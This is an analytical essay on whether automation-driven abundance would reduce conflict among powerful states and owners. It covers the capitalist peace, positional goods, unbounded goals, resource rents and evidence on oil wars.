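No state has faced a thousandfold expansion, but many have become much richer than they once were. The idea that this has made market economies more peaceful is called the capitalist peace. Gartzke (2023), in *Economic Freedom, Development and Casualties in Interstate Conflict*, explains it by a change in what governments want. In a farming economy, wealth comes from land, so a ruler gets richer by conquering more of it. In an advanced economy, wealth comes mostly from capital and skilled people. Labour becomes expensive, so it costs more to garrison a conquered province, and the province is less worth having because raw materials have tended to get cheaper. Rich states therefore usually prefer buying resources to seizing them.

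Rich states still fight, however. Gartzke distinguishes conflicts over resources, which one side can enjoy only by depriving the other, from conflicts over policy, such as who governs a country or which bloc it joins. He finds that development makes states less willing to fight over territory and more inclined to use force far from home over policy. The 1991 Gulf War involved both motives. Iraq fought alone for Kuwait's oil and cash, while the United States led a coalition of 33 other countries to restore the old borders. Because territorial wars tend to be the deadliest, Gartzke expects richer states to suffer and inflict fewer battle deaths, and three separate conflict datasets support this. He adds that when rich states disagree over something fundamental, as in the two world wars, the fighting is likely to be especially bloody.

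This supports the idea that wealth reduces the desire to take other people's land. But Gartzke's explanation depends on features of today's economy that self-replicating factories would change. Conquest stopped being profitable partly because wealth came to depend more on people's skills and less on land and minerals, and full automation could partly reverse that. Robots could garrison a province and work its mines without expensive labour. And if factories can copy machines and replace skilled workers, the inputs still worth capturing are the ones they can't copy, like ore and land.

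The statistical evidence is also disputed. In 2007 Gartzke argued that capitalism, rather than democracy, explains why democracies so rarely fight one another. Dafoe (2011), in *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace*, found that this result depended on leaving out certain communist countries and all years before 1966, on controls for region, and on a faulty adjustment for time. Wealth may still have an effect, but Dafoe's criticism shows that it can't replace democracy as the explanation. Schneider's review *Economics and Conflict* (2010, revised 2023) also favors democracy as the explanation, citing an evaluation that found democracy's link with peace more robust than the link between smoking and lung cancer. The dispute matters for any forecast about automated abundance because factories could make a dictatorship as rich as a democracy.

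Schneider reports that war becomes less likely as the whole world develops economically, but that two states are no less likely to fight each other when both are developed. If that pattern holds, plenty might do more for peace when many countries have it than when a few powers do. Theory doesn't settle whether prosperity prevents war, because it gives a country more to lose but also makes it a richer prize to attack.

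Mousseau (2012), in *Capitalist Development and Civil War*, attributes peace to market capitalism rather than to development in general. His study concerns wars within countries, so it is only indirect evidence about rivalry between great powers. Still, self-replicating factories could create abundance without markets. A state that owned a complete set could make what it needed without trade, which is thought to be one of the things that keep rich countries from fighting. Research that Schneider reviews finds that trade in manufactured goods deters conflict more than trade in food and other unmanufactured goods, and that trade in metals and natural resources may even make war more likely. If every power made its own manufactured goods, raw materials would account for much of the remaining trade.

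### Growth and rivalry before 1914

The great powers industrialised quickly between 1870 and 1914, but they kept competing. European states divided up most of Africa, Britain and Germany raced to build battleships, and the period ended in the First World War. In *Nations in conflict*, Choucri and North (1975) used a history of these years and a statistical model to describe a spiral in which growing states expanded abroad until their interests collided, the collisions led to higher military spending and rival alliances, and the result was "almost inevitably" war. Their approach became known as lateral pressure theory, after the outward push of growing states. According to *The Theory of Lateral Pressure*, trouble starts when the spheres of influence of two expanding states overlap.

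This is the strongest historical evidence against the idea that growth reduces rivalry, though it covers only a single period that ended in a great war. The industrial countries also grew quickly after 1945, and the major powers have not fought a war with one another since the 1950s. Nuclear weapons and a different system of alliances may explain the contrast. Rapid growth, then, doesn't reliably produce either peace or war.

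The powers of 1914 were also one another's customers. In 1910, Norman Angell's book *The Great Illusion* argued that conquest no longer paid and that a war between them would be irrational. Defense Priorities' *So long to the capitalist peace* (2022) treats both the First World War and Russia's invasion of Ukraine as evidence against such theories. Angell later protested that he had never called war impossible, and the economic ruin of Europe fits his claim that war doesn't pay. Gartzke regards the invasion of Ukraine as a throwback that leaves the longer trend intact. Both defences are reasonable, but they offer little reassurance if only a handful of actors own self-replicating factories, since a single leader who misjudges the costs, or doesn't care about them, could start a war.

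Studies disagree about whether trade in this era reduced conflict. Barbieri's *Economic Interdependence* examined pairs of states from 1870 to 1938 and found that those with closely linked economies had more military disputes, but that these links had no effect on the number of wars. The data contain 270 disputes but only 14 wars, too few to show much about trade's effect on war. As Schneider recounts, later researchers found that trade did have a peaceful effect when they accounted for how powerful each state was, and another study found that protectionist states got into more disputes before 1914 than free-trading ones. *Economic interdependence and the likelihood of war*, a review of work published between 1977 and 2022, stresses that researchers have neglected the conditions that strengthen or weaken the effect of trade.

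Drexler could fairly answer that the boom before 1914 was nothing like the one he has in mind. Even growth of 3 per cent a year for 44 years gives less than a fourfold increase, and no government had to decide how to respond to all of it at once. But if factories multiply in yearly steps and leaders respond to each step separately, their position could be closer to that of the powers before 1914 than to the one Drexler describes.

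Growth can also give rivals a new reason to fight, even if neither wants the other's land. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) models a dominant state that controls a weaker state's access to resources or markets. The dominant state fears how strong the other might become and can't credibly promise not to hold it back. The weaker state invests too little because it expects to keep only part of what it builds. It may choose war even though it would probably lose, because victory would let it grow freely. In the model, peace lasts as long as the growth lost to these restrictions is worth less than what a war would destroy. Monteiro and Debs use the theory to explain why Germany and Japan went to war against stronger powers in the Second World War.

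Applied to self-replicating factories, the model leads to the opposite conclusion from Drexler's. If a state could multiply its output a thousandfold but a rival refused to sell it the last few parts it needed, the state would lose enormous growth and might think a war to obtain those parts worthwhile. Monteiro and Debs argue that strong international trade rules reduce the danger, because a dominant state then loses more by singling out one country. The prospect of thousandfold growth makes an actor cautious only if it expects a share, and gives an actor that expects to be shut out far more reason to fight than ordinary growth would.

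## Wants that more output does not satisfy

An actor that is sure of its share of the growth could still want things that growth can't provide. It might want to outrank its rivals, but two rivals can't both outrank each other, however much their factories produce. Or it might have a goal that no amount of output would fully achieve, such as creating as many happy people as possible. Either want would undermine premise 2, that an actor cares less about gaining a larger share as it grows richer, but the two wants differ in how much room they leave for a settlement.

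### Goods that only some people can have

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) without defining it clearly. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, takes him to mean a scarce good whose supply can barely be increased, if at all, without a loss of quality. Hirsch's examples include Old Master paintings, leadership jobs and tourist destinations that few people have discovered. Nobody can make more Old Masters, and an undiscovered beach loses what attracts tourists to it when many of them visit.

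When growth can't increase the supply of a good, people get it by being ahead of others in something else, usually money or qualifications. If three attractive jobs are open, they go to the three best-qualified applicants. When more people want the jobs, everyone studies for longer, and still only three people get them. Hirsch thought growth made this competition worse, because once people have enough food, clothing and shelter, they turn to these goods and waste much of the effort they spend outbidding one another.

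The economist Robert Frank uses the term for goods that people judge mainly by comparison, which is closer to its meaning in the example of Musk's castle. In this sense, people can compete over houses even though factories could make any number of them. On Hirsch's account, people would bid against each other for a stretch of coast even if none of them cared what the neighbours had.

*Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank, 2005) asks readers to choose between a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000. Frank reports that most people pick the smaller house, but that most would also take four weeks' holiday where others get six over two weeks where others get one. People therefore give up leisure to pay for bigger houses, and because everyone does it, hardly anyone's house gets bigger relative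 to other people's. Frank compares this to an arms race. A country with fewer comforts than its rival may feel some discomfort, but one with fewer weapons may lose its independence, so both countries overspend on weapons.

These contests can use a lot of material. Frank describes how the richest Americans built larger houses, which changed what people slightly less rich considered acceptable, and so on down the income scale. The median new house grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, although the median earner's income rose by only about 15 per cent over roughly the same period. *Assume the Positional*, a comment on Frank's work, accepts that positional goods are scarce but argues that various mechanisms reduce the waste and that he overstates the case for taxing it. That dispute is about what a government should do, but rival great powers have no government above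 them that could tax their monuments or missiles.

### How many people would pay for rank

Frank's examples resemble the questions in a survey by Solnick and Hemenway, *Is More Always Better?* (1998). They asked 257 students and staff at Harvard's school of public health to imagine two worlds with the same prices. In one, the respondent earned $50,000 a year and other people earned $25,000. In the other, the respondent earned $100,000 and other people earned $200,000. About half chose the first world, accepting half the income in order to earn more than other people. Concern for rank was strongest for attractiveness and a supervisor's praise, and weakest for holidays.

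Later surveys found a similar pattern across goods. *Do You Enjoy Having More Than Others?* (Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson, 2007) found that people in a random sample of Swedes cared a lot about their rank in income and cars but much less about their rank in leisure and car safety. The contrast was less sharp in a 2005 study quoted in *Mea Culpa*, a round-up of such studies by the economist Robin Hanson. People in that study cared more about rank in houses and cars, but they also cared considerably about rank in holidays and insurance.

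In *Revisiting Positional Choice*, Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024) asked 1,552 people in Germany whether they would rather be better off than others or better off in absolute terms, with "no preference" as a third option. For income, the choice was between €3,000 a month while others got €2,000 and €4,000 while others got €6,000. Only 32.8 per cent chose to be ahead of others, even though this meant giving up only a quarter of the larger income. The share was 25.3 per cent for leisure and 16.4 per cent for debt. A child's IQ was the only item for which more people chose being ahead than the larger amount. People who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose being ahead on everything except debt, which suggests that the questions measure roughly what they are meant to.

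The gap between a half and a third is probably due partly to the "no preference" option and partly to the Harvard sample. Either figure means that many people, perhaps most, would rather have more than be ahead of others. But German respondents who were satisfied with their income leaned slightly more towards rank, though the link was statistically significant only when the analysis included all the other attitudes the survey measured. Behringer and colleagues suspect that some people chose the larger income because they felt short of money. If so, abundance would remove their reason for choosing it, which would weaken the optimists' case.

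People can prefer higher rank for practical reasons, not just vanity. A child who is cleverer than their peers has a better chance at one of Hirsch's scarce jobs. And although the surveys asked respondents to assume fixed prices, they may have found it hard to believe that a house by the sea would cost the same if everyone else earned twice as much as they did.

Caplan (2025), in *People Barely Care About Relative Income*, prefers to judge how much people care about relative income by what they do. Anyone can become relatively rich by moving to a poorer neighbourhood or country, he argues, but almost nobody moves for that reason. Readers replied that people compare themselves with their peers, and that an American who moves to Manila doesn't start measuring success against Filipinos. Frank's evidence supports the readers. In one study he cites, a woman whose sister's husband earned more than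 her own was 16 to 25 per cent more likely than other women to look for paid work.

Competition over rank is harder to resolve among powerful actors than among ordinary people, because a great power can't move away from its peers, the other great powers. If self-replicating factories make all of them a thousand times richer, their ranking may not change.

### Whether a contest for rank has to use anything up

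In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that his grandchildren's generation would work 15 hours a week. Critics of the idea of a "post-scarcity" economy say the world is already rich enough to give everyone a decent life, but people still work hard because they compete for money, power and status, and because work gives them a purpose. They argue that more output would change neither motive. Status, security, energy and physical space would stay scarce, and the winners of the automated economy would keep competing with one another at a faster pace. Keynes partly anticipated this when he allowed that the desire to be above other people might be insatiable.

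Health can be abundant, despite the critics' claim that it never can, because keeping a person healthy takes a steady amount of upkeep rather than an ever-growing one. Most people care about their status among friends, colleagues or fellow enthusiasts, and there is no limit to the number of such circles, though the critics tend to treat status as a single ranking. People could also live comfortably in a very unequal world. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander tells anxious Silicon Valley professionals that even if a few oligarchs end up owning everything, "you'll be fine", with a moon of your own in somebody else's galaxy. He calculates in his follow-up, *Open Thread 415*, that after a hundredfold expansion, redistributing only 1 per cent of wealth would keep people who own nothing as well off as they are now.

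*Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* objects to a future in which some people buy up galaxies while a permanent underclass is merely rich by 2026 standards. That underclass's grievance is a different problem from rivalry among the owners. Having many small circles in which to seek status does little to reduce that rivalry, because only one state can be the most powerful.

How much output such a rivalry would absorb depends on how the contest works. Take two rivals, each with income *y*, who spend *x* and *x′* on display, and let each one's chance of coming first equal its share of their combined spending. If coming first is worth *v*, and satisfaction from everything else grows with the logarithm of what is left, the first rival chooses *x* to maximise

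ln(*y* − *x*) + *v* · *x* / (*x* + *x′*)

The other rival does the same. They end up spending equal amounts, at the point where a little more display would gain exactly as much as it costs:

*x* = *vy* / (4 + *v*)

If *v* is 1, each spends a fifth of its income. That fraction doesn't depend on *y*, so if both become a thousand times richer, they still spend a fifth. Their monuments are then a thousand times as large, but each still has an even chance of coming first.

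The result is worse if the rivals' other wants are easier to satisfy. When each doubling of comfort is worth half as much as the previous one, almost no violent grab is worth attempting, but the same contentment could lead rivals to compete through spending on display. Two such rivals who start out spending a fifth of their income on display would spend about 94.5 per cent of it that way once they were a thousand times richer, because more comfort would add little.

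Spending often doesn't buy rank, though the model assumes it does. Owning more factories doesn't make anyone world chess champion, for example. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that when machines satisfy most needs, people will pay for live theatre, handmade goods and proof that a human was involved, which are prized because factories can't mass-produce them. Alexander gives the example of St Veronica, who is said to have given Jesus a cloth to wipe his face. She has churches and a feast day, while Jerusalem's richest olive merchant of that year is forgotten. He thinks anyone who wants to be remembered should aim for something like that rather than a moon 20 per cent bigger than everyone else's.

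Contests for rank need not consume land, energy or machines, but powerful actors may still choose ones that do. Before 1914, Britain and Germany competed to build battleships. The race to the Moon in the 1960s was also partly about prestige. It was very expensive, but it took no territory from anyone. If abundance led states towards contests like the Moon race, they would still be competing, but in a way most people would prefer.

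### Goals with no finishing point

Unlike somebody who wants to be first, somebody who wants as many flourishing lives as possible can never fully satisfy that want. If every life counts equally and each takes the same resources, the millionth planet full of people is worth as much as the first, so value is linear in resources. The desire for territory is linear almost by definition. Knowledge is less clear, because a person might value every discovery equally but find that each one takes more resources than the last.

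Unbounded goals don't have to be linear, since logarithmic value has no ceiling either. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) suggests how large the gap between satiable and unbounded goals can be. MacAskill thinks that a familiar kind of utopia, much like present society but with plenty of everything and without the worst flaws, might be only slightly better than today's world when compared with the best future people could achieve. For someone who believes this, making everyone on Earth rich would achieve only a small part of what they want.

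Selfish goals can be linear too, like that of the owner who wanted the other half of the planet in order to live twice as long. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe a person who collects galaxies the way others collect coins and one who wants more and more shrines to himself. They argue that people who grow rich enough will satisfy their other wants first and then put nearly everything into whichever want has the most slowly diminishing returns.

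That makes today's behaviour a poor guide to how owners will act when they are much richer. Imagine an owner whose satisfaction is the natural logarithm of what it spends on comfort, plus a hundredth of a point for each unit it spends on shrines, where one unit equals its present holdings. It builds no shrines until it has a hundred units, because until then spending more on comfort adds more satisfaction. With a thousand units, it spends 900 on shrines. This owner should accept up to a 37 per cent chance of failure to seize nine-tenths of a world a thousand times larger rather than settle for half, compared with 8 per cent for an owner that cares only about comfort.

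### Dividing a large total

Actors with different goals can often do better than an even split of resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia while a minority wants as much happiness in the universe as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted.

A deal that leaves both sides close to their goals requires abundant resources. Suppose country A wants good lives for its own citizens and achieves a fraction *r*/(*r* + 1) of that goal with *r* units of resources. Country B wants as many lives as possible and values every unit equally, so the fraction it achieves is its share of all the units. If there are only two units, an even split gives each country 50 per cent of its goal, and either would lose a lot by giving up part of its share. If there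 are 1,000 units, an even split gives A 99.8 per cent and B 50 per cent, while giving A 20 units and B 980 gives A 95 per cent and B 98 per cent. B could offer A a lot in return for those 480 units, and A would lose little by accepting, provided it could trust a country with 49 times its resources.

Now replace A with country C, which wants as much untouched wilderness as possible and also values every unit equally. B can't settle people on land that C keeps empty. Their shares add up to 100 percent whether there are a thousand units or a million, so growth gives each of them more but doesn't end their conflict.

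Actors with incompatible goals might still agree to share. If a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, each can expect an average of 40 per cent of the original total from fighting and 50 per cent from an even split. So incompatible goals don't make war rational, but they do give each side a reason to compete for every percentage point.

Some goals that look incompatible can be combined. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could agree to create beings who have both. If such beings gave each group 90 per cent of what it wanted from the same resources, both would far prefer this to taking half the resources each. But Moorhouse and MacAskill think large gains are unlikely when each side's linear goal calls for something very specific. They also warn that similar outlooks can be the hardest to reconcile.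 Two people who both prize worship but serve different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, because nobody can worship both gods in the same act.

Differences in values also make extortion possible. If B cares about animals and C doesn't, C can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless B hands over some of its resources. B is worse off whether it gives in or refuses. Self-replicating factories would make it easy to carry out such a threat on a vast scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit they have not studied threats closely, but they think that even a small share of resources used this way could cancel much of the good that trade does.

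### What rulers and owners want

The best numbers concern charity. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the total wealth of billionaires at about $16 trillion. At a 5 per cent return after inflation, that yields $800 billion a year, of which billionaires give away around $50 billion, or 6 per cent. This is weak evidence that great wealth doesn't turn people towards unbounded altruism, and even weaker evidence about their other goals. Billionaires can't spend most of the remainder on comfort and mostly leave it invested, which is consistent with loving to win, wanting to keep control of a company, planning for the distant future, or not having decided what to do with it.

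There is some reason to expect altruists to be more common among people with linear goals than among people in general. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess, very roughly, that they would be ten times as common. If one powerful person in a hundred were an altruist, that guess would imply that one in ten of the powerful people with linear goals was an altruist, and the other nine wanted something else.

Predictions about what the leaders of AI companies would choose rest on little more than judgements of their character. In the comments on *On Owning Galaxies*, Alexander argues that the head of such a company would have to be extraordinarily megalomaniac to risk prison by plotting to rule the world when he could safely become a trillionaire. Another commenter replies that being a trillionaire is nothing compared with being "King of the Lightcone", the ruler of everything that a ship from Earth could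 ever reach. Neither has any evidence about how such a person would choose, and people who fight their way to the top of a company or a state may differ from survey respondents in how they weigh wealth against power.

What states want is even harder to infer, because their aims can change with the government. Gartzke finds that rich states fight less over land and more over policy, which suggests that wealth satisfies some of their wants but not their desire for influence. No state has yet been rich enough to show what it would do with far more wealth, so a ruler's current choices don't reveal whether, with a hundred times today's wealth, that ruler would be content or would start building shrines.

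## Resources that factories cannot copy

A ruler who wants more shrines needs land for them, and the factories that build them need ore and energy. These fixed resources are the main test of premise 3, that nothing a rich actor still wants is both scarce and worth fighting for.

### How cheap machines make land expensive

The economist David Ricardo explained in 1817 how the owners of good land can grow rich without doing anything. His theory of rent was about farming, but it also applies to robots. Suppose a robot crew can dig ten tons of metal a year from rich ground, five from middling ground and two from poor ground. The rich ground has room for 100 crews, the middling ground for another 100, and the poor ground for any number.

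The first 100 crews all work on rich ground, and its owners can charge almost nothing while some of it lies empty. Later crews have to work middling ground, where each digs five tons a year. The owners of the rich ground can then charge a rent of five tons, because a crew that pays it still keeps as much as a crew on middling ground. When crews start on the poor ground, the rent rises to eight tons on the rich ground and three on the middling. Once 300 crews are at work, they dig 1,700 tons a year, and the landowners collect 1,100 tons, or 65 per cent.

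The landowners' share then depends on whether the poor ground runs out. If it is endless, another 700 crews would raise output to 3,100 tons while rents stayed at 1,100, so the landowners' share would fall to 35 per cent. If it fills up, robot owners bid against one another for places to dig until nearly everything beyond the cost of keeping the robots running goes to the landowners. So more machines make the best resources more valuable, but resource owners end up with most of the income only if no poorer resources are left to use.

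Land can also become more expensive relative to other things even if its own price doesn't change. If a house costs $300,000 to build on a $100,000 plot, the plot is a quarter of the total cost. If robots can build the same house for $3,000, the plot's share rises to 97 per cent. Buyers who save $297,000 on the building will probably also offer more for the plot.

### What resources earn today

Natural resources now earn about 5 per cent of the world's income, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel that takes the figure from Eden and Kuruc's *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (2024). The share was much larger in the distant past and shows few signs of recovering. It would be much larger today if it included urban land, but people pay for urban land mainly to be near other people, and that would matter less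 to a factory without workers.

Trammell thinks the share would presumably reach 100 per cent if people eventually filled the world with solar panels and robot factories, but that it could stay low for a long time first. In Ricardo's terms, plenty of poor land is still available. For the price of the median American house, someone could buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana and put solar panels on it.

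Binder reaches a similar conclusion about minerals. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, and the Earth holds enough minerals for economies far larger than today's, so even a large rise in the cost of extraction would barely slow growth. This holds up to a point. If every ton of ore took ten times as much equipment and energy to extract, mining would grow from 1 per cent of the economy to about 9 per cent. At a hundred times as much, it would take up about half. Minerals therefore wouldn't limit growth early on, but they could seriously limit it later if miners had to work ever poorer rock and technology didn't keep up.

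Both percentages measure what resources earn while people are free to buy them, not how much damage a shortage could do. An economy might spend a thousandth of its income on some metal and still stop functioning if it lost the whole supply. A seller who refuses to sell can therefore have far more power than one would guess from a resource's share of income. But such power tends to be temporary if the buyer's engineers can find a substitute or open a mine elsewhere.

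### Which resources run short first

Machine tools and chips would run short first, but factories can make more of them. Among fixed resources, Binder expects cheap oil to run out first, once the economy has grown severalfold. Coal and natural gas would last much longer, though burning them would damage the climate. An economy that gave up fossil fuels could run on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants. At today's costs, the switch would lengthen the economy's doubling time from about one year towards two.

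The table gives a rough order for energy, on the assumption that energy use grows in proportion to output and that output doubles in four years, then in two, and then every year. The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the energy the Sun emits.

| What runs short | Growth in the economy | Years after full automation | Possible way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap oil | 4- to 8-fold | 6 to 7 | Other fuels, solar and nuclear power |
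| Room for waste heat on Earth | 100- to 1,000-fold | 11 to 14 | Greater efficiency, factories in space |
| Sunlight falling on Earth | About 9,000-fold | 17 | Nuclear power, solar collectors in space |
| The Sun's whole output | About 20 trillion-fold | 48 | Other stars |

The last row shows how quickly doubling uses up resources that look inexhaustible. It is not a forecast, since nobody knows how to build collectors around a star or whether anyone would want to. An owner with unbounded goals could reach the limits of the solar system within a human lifetime, while an owner who only wanted a rich material life for everyone would stop before reaching the second row.

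Particular places will become scarce before anything runs short worldwide. According to Trammell, American firms are already building data centres in the United Arab Emirates and other Gulf states because of the oil there rather than the workers. If each power wants the cheapest energy and the richest ore for its own factories, a few deserts and mountain ranges could become very valuable while most of the world's land stayed cheap. A power could still rent such a place, as it usually would today.

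### Whether conquest would pay

Trading with a rich country usually beats conquering it today, partly because, as in Gartzke's account of the capitalist peace, its wealth depends so much on its people's skills. An invader can't easily seize those skills. Workers can flee, strike or sabotage machines, and fighting kills some of the people whose work made the country valuable. Trade provides much of the same benefit without these problems.

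Full automation would remove this protection. Once machines can do any job, people's labour is worth no more than the cheap machine work that could replace it, so they live on what they own. A conqueror with its own robots could run the captured land, mines and factories even if the inhabitants fled or refused to work, and a ruthless one would have little reason to keep them alive.

Conquest was very profitable when wealth came mainly from land. The historian Richard Saller has estimated, very roughly, that building and improvement raised the Roman Empire's output per person by perhaps 25 per cent over three centuries. In the same period, conquest increased its population from about 5 million to more than 60 million. Industrialization then made investment at home far more profitable than conquest, while modern weapons wrecked the factories that an invader might have wanted.

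Self-replicating factories would not simply bring back the Roman situation, because a machine that is easy to steal is also easy to copy. Suppose two countries each have 100 factories and can double that number every year. If one captures all the other's factories undamaged, it has 200, which it would have had a year later anyway. The losing side might also lock or wipe the software, leaving the winner with only scrap metal. Fighting a war for machines that are multiplying this fast makes little sense unless the aim is to remove a rival.

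Land is different because waiting doesn't produce more of it. During the boom, land earns a small share of income, so there is little reason to fight over it. Its share rises as the good sites fill up, and by then a war also does less lasting damage, since an economy that loses half its factories can replace them in a year. Leaders would therefore be most tempted to seize land towards the end of the boom, or earlier if they see that point coming and decide not to wait.

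Past occupations partly test the claim that people are hard to steal. Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, examined what occupiers extracted from industrial societies during Germany's occupations in both world wars, the French seizure of the Ruhr in the 1920s, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. He found that ruthless occupiers could make defeated populations work for them. He argues that modern societies are especially vulnerable to coercion, so an occupier who offers food and threatens violence can suppress resistance and keep the economy running, in some cases for decades.

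If he is right, the need for human labour protects countries less than the argument above assumes, so automation would change less. It would mostly spare a conqueror the work of repression, so conquest could also be profitable for governments unwilling to be as brutal as those in his cases. But whether a war is worthwhile depends on more than the wealth a conqueror can extract. Germany and Japan took a great deal from the countries they occupied and were then defeated by the coalitions their conquests had provoked.

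### What countries have fought over

Oil is the obvious resource to study, because armies and industries have depended on it for a century and most of it lies in a few places. Meierding (2020), in *The Oil Wars Myth*, argues that countries do not start major wars to get it. She examined 180 conflicts that took place in oil-bearing territory between 1912 and 2010 and sorted them into four groups:

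- minor clashes over oil, such as the dispute over the waters around the Falkland Islands;
- attacks on oil fields during wars that began for other reasons, such as Germany's drive into the Caucasus in the Second World War;
- a seizure of oil for a larger political purpose, of which she finds one example, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990;
- fights that happened where there was oil but were about something else.

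Iraq's invasion of Kuwait is the hardest case for Meierding's argument. Saddam Hussein wanted Kuwait's oil, but she concludes from his government's archives that he invaded mainly out of fear. He believed the United States was trying to overthrow him, partly by manipulating the oil price, and saw the invasion as his only escape.

*Roundtable 13-4* (Karam, Ashford and colleagues, 2021) contains a discussion of Meierding's book and her reply to criticisms. Emma Ashford thinks that more than 85 per cent of the conflicts in the book had little to do with oil, and that its categories are defined so that no conflict could count as an oil war. Jeff Colgan objects that oil can help to cause a war without being the only cause. Meierding accepts this, and claims only that oil has not been the main reason for starting a war, except possibly in Kuwait. Even this narrower claim counts against the idea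 that scarcity leads directly to war, because few resources have mattered as much as oil.

She argues that four problems deter governments. Invasion damages wells and refineries. Occupation provokes resistance from local people. Other countries may respond with sanctions or armies. And companies hesitate to invest in oil fields when they don't know who will own them in ten years.

In January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and President Trump said that the United States would take back oil that had been "stolen from us". In *Explaining Trump's Oil Grab*, Meierding (2026) admits that the raid may be an exception to her theory, although the administration had other motives too. The first three of the four costs in her theory were low, because the raid left the oil industry undamaged, American forces stayed offshore and no country was prepared to retaliate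 seriously. She thinks the administration overlooked the fourth, the cost of investment. Restoring Venezuela's former output would take an estimated $100 billion over ten years, and the oil companies were reluctant to spend it.

Automation would probably weaken three of these deterrents. Robots could quickly rebuild damaged equipment, an occupier would not depend on local workers, and a government with its own factories would not have to persuade an oil company to invest. The risk that other countries would punish the attacker would remain, but it depends on their strength and willingness to act, and it falls as one power pulls ahead of the rest. Meierding's evidence from the past century is therefore less reassuring about a world in which most of the deterrents she identifies no longer apply.

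The raid also shows that leaders act on their own beliefs about whether seizing resources is profitable. In 2016, Trump was already complaining that the United States had failed to take Iraq's oil, and he said that the spoils used to belong to the victor (Klare, 2026, *Take the Oil*). A leader who thinks this way may seize a resource even when an economist would advise buying it.

Countries clash over oil fairly often, even if they may rarely fight serious wars over it. Caselli, Morelli and Rohner (2015), in *The geography of interstate resource wars*, reasoned that if countries fight over oil, they should do so more often when it lies near a border, where an army can reach it easily. They measured the distance from oil fields to the nearest border or coastline for 606 pairs of neighbouring countries between 1946 and 2008. They compared each country's relations with its different neighbours,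 allowing for wealth, military strength, democracy and trade.

In the 2013 working paper, Caselli and colleagues estimate that two countries without oil have a 3.1 per cent chance of a violent dispute each year. The chance rises to 11.6 per cent when one has oil right at the border, but is about the same as with no oil when that oil is very far away. If both have oil, a dispute is more likely when their oil lies at different distances from the border. The chance is 8.6 per cent when one country's oil is at the border and the other's is remote, compared with 4.1 per cent when both countries' oil is equally far away. Most of these disputes are blockades, raids and clashes, so the results are compatible with Meierding's. But the risk of full-scale war also rises, from an average of 0.4 per cent a year to 2.6 per cent in the most dangerous arrangement.

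Distance helps to separate two explanations. Oil money might make a country more aggressive wherever the oil is, but the oil's location would matter only if countries wanted to capture or protect the oil itself. The evidence is weaker when Caselli and colleagues compare the same pair of countries before and after a discovery. Most of the effects keep the same direction but are no longer statistically significant, because too few discoveries changed where a pair's oil lay. Unmeasured differences between pairs could therefore explain part of the pattern.

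For two countries with self-replicating factories, the finding about uneven positions matters most. Each could have as many machines as it wanted, but copying factories would not even out their ore or sunlight. If machines can travel and fight without long supply lines, distance may protect remote deposits less than it did in these data.

### When scarcity makes war more tempting

*A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues, 2012) shows that whether a shortage makes a resource more worth fighting for depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how far buyers cut their purchases when the price rises. In the model, one country has a limited stock of a resource and another has none. In each period, the second country decides how heavily to arm and whether to keep buying or invade. An invasion captures part of the remaining stock and destroys the rest.

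If the elasticity is 0.5, buyers find it hard to do without the resource, and halving the amount on sale quadruples the price, so total spending doubles. The buyer spends more as the stock runs down and has a growing reason to seize what is left. If the elasticity is 2, halving the amount raises the price by only 41 per cent and total spending falls by 29 per cent, so the incentive to invade shrinks as the resource runs out. Estimates for oil that Acemoglu and colleagues cite are below 1, even in the long run.

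Competition among sellers can make war more likely. No single oil firm owns enough to affect the chance of war, so each ignores how its own pumping contributes to it. If firms expect an invasion, they pump faster to sell what they can before they lose it. When demand is inelastic, this makes the remaining oil more tempting to seize and brings the invasion forward. In the model, if the invader can capture nearly all the oil, war occurs no matter how terrible it would be for the invaded country.

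A government that takes control of a resource's sales can sometimes keep the peace by selling more slowly, but it can also cause a war that a free market would have avoided. The government can't commit to a long-term price, so the buyer has to stay armed in every period to get good terms, and if staying armed costs enough, fighting a single war becomes cheaper.

The War of the Pacific, which began in 1879, illustrates both halves of the theory. Chile fought Bolivia and Peru over fertiliser deposits that farmers badly needed, and winning increased its treasury by 900 per cent. A few decades later, chemists learned to make nitrogen fertiliser from air, and the deposits lost most of their value.

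Automated engineering might make demand for many resources elastic by finding substitutes. If factories can replace copper with aluminium, or oil with solar power, the owners of copper and oil have less to fear. But every factory still needs some form of energy and land to stand on. Land and sunlight don't run down as oil does, but they become scarcer as more machines need them. This could raise their value even faster than in the model, where the number of buyers doesn't grow. Conflict may therefore shift from particular ores back to territory and energy.

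Whether resource owners' share of income climbs towards 100 per cent also depends largely on whether machines can do without those resources. Powerful actors would therefore probably be most tempted to seize fixed resources in a future where those resources earn almost all income. In the nearer future, when they still earn around 5 per cent and factories can switch between materials, premise 3 looks fairly safe.

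### Turning a lead into a permanent share

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, and no country owns the rest. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a speculative essay by Davidson, considers what might happen if one country reached that unowned energy first.

Suppose better technology gives one country 90 per cent of the world's output. If everyone stays on Earth, that lead is temporary, because the leader eventually runs out of useful things to invent and the others catch up by copying what it has. But if the leader claims 90 per cent of the solar system's resources while it is ahead, the others can copy all its inventions and still have only a tenth of the energy and material to use them with. The leader would not have to invade anyone or take anything that another country already held.

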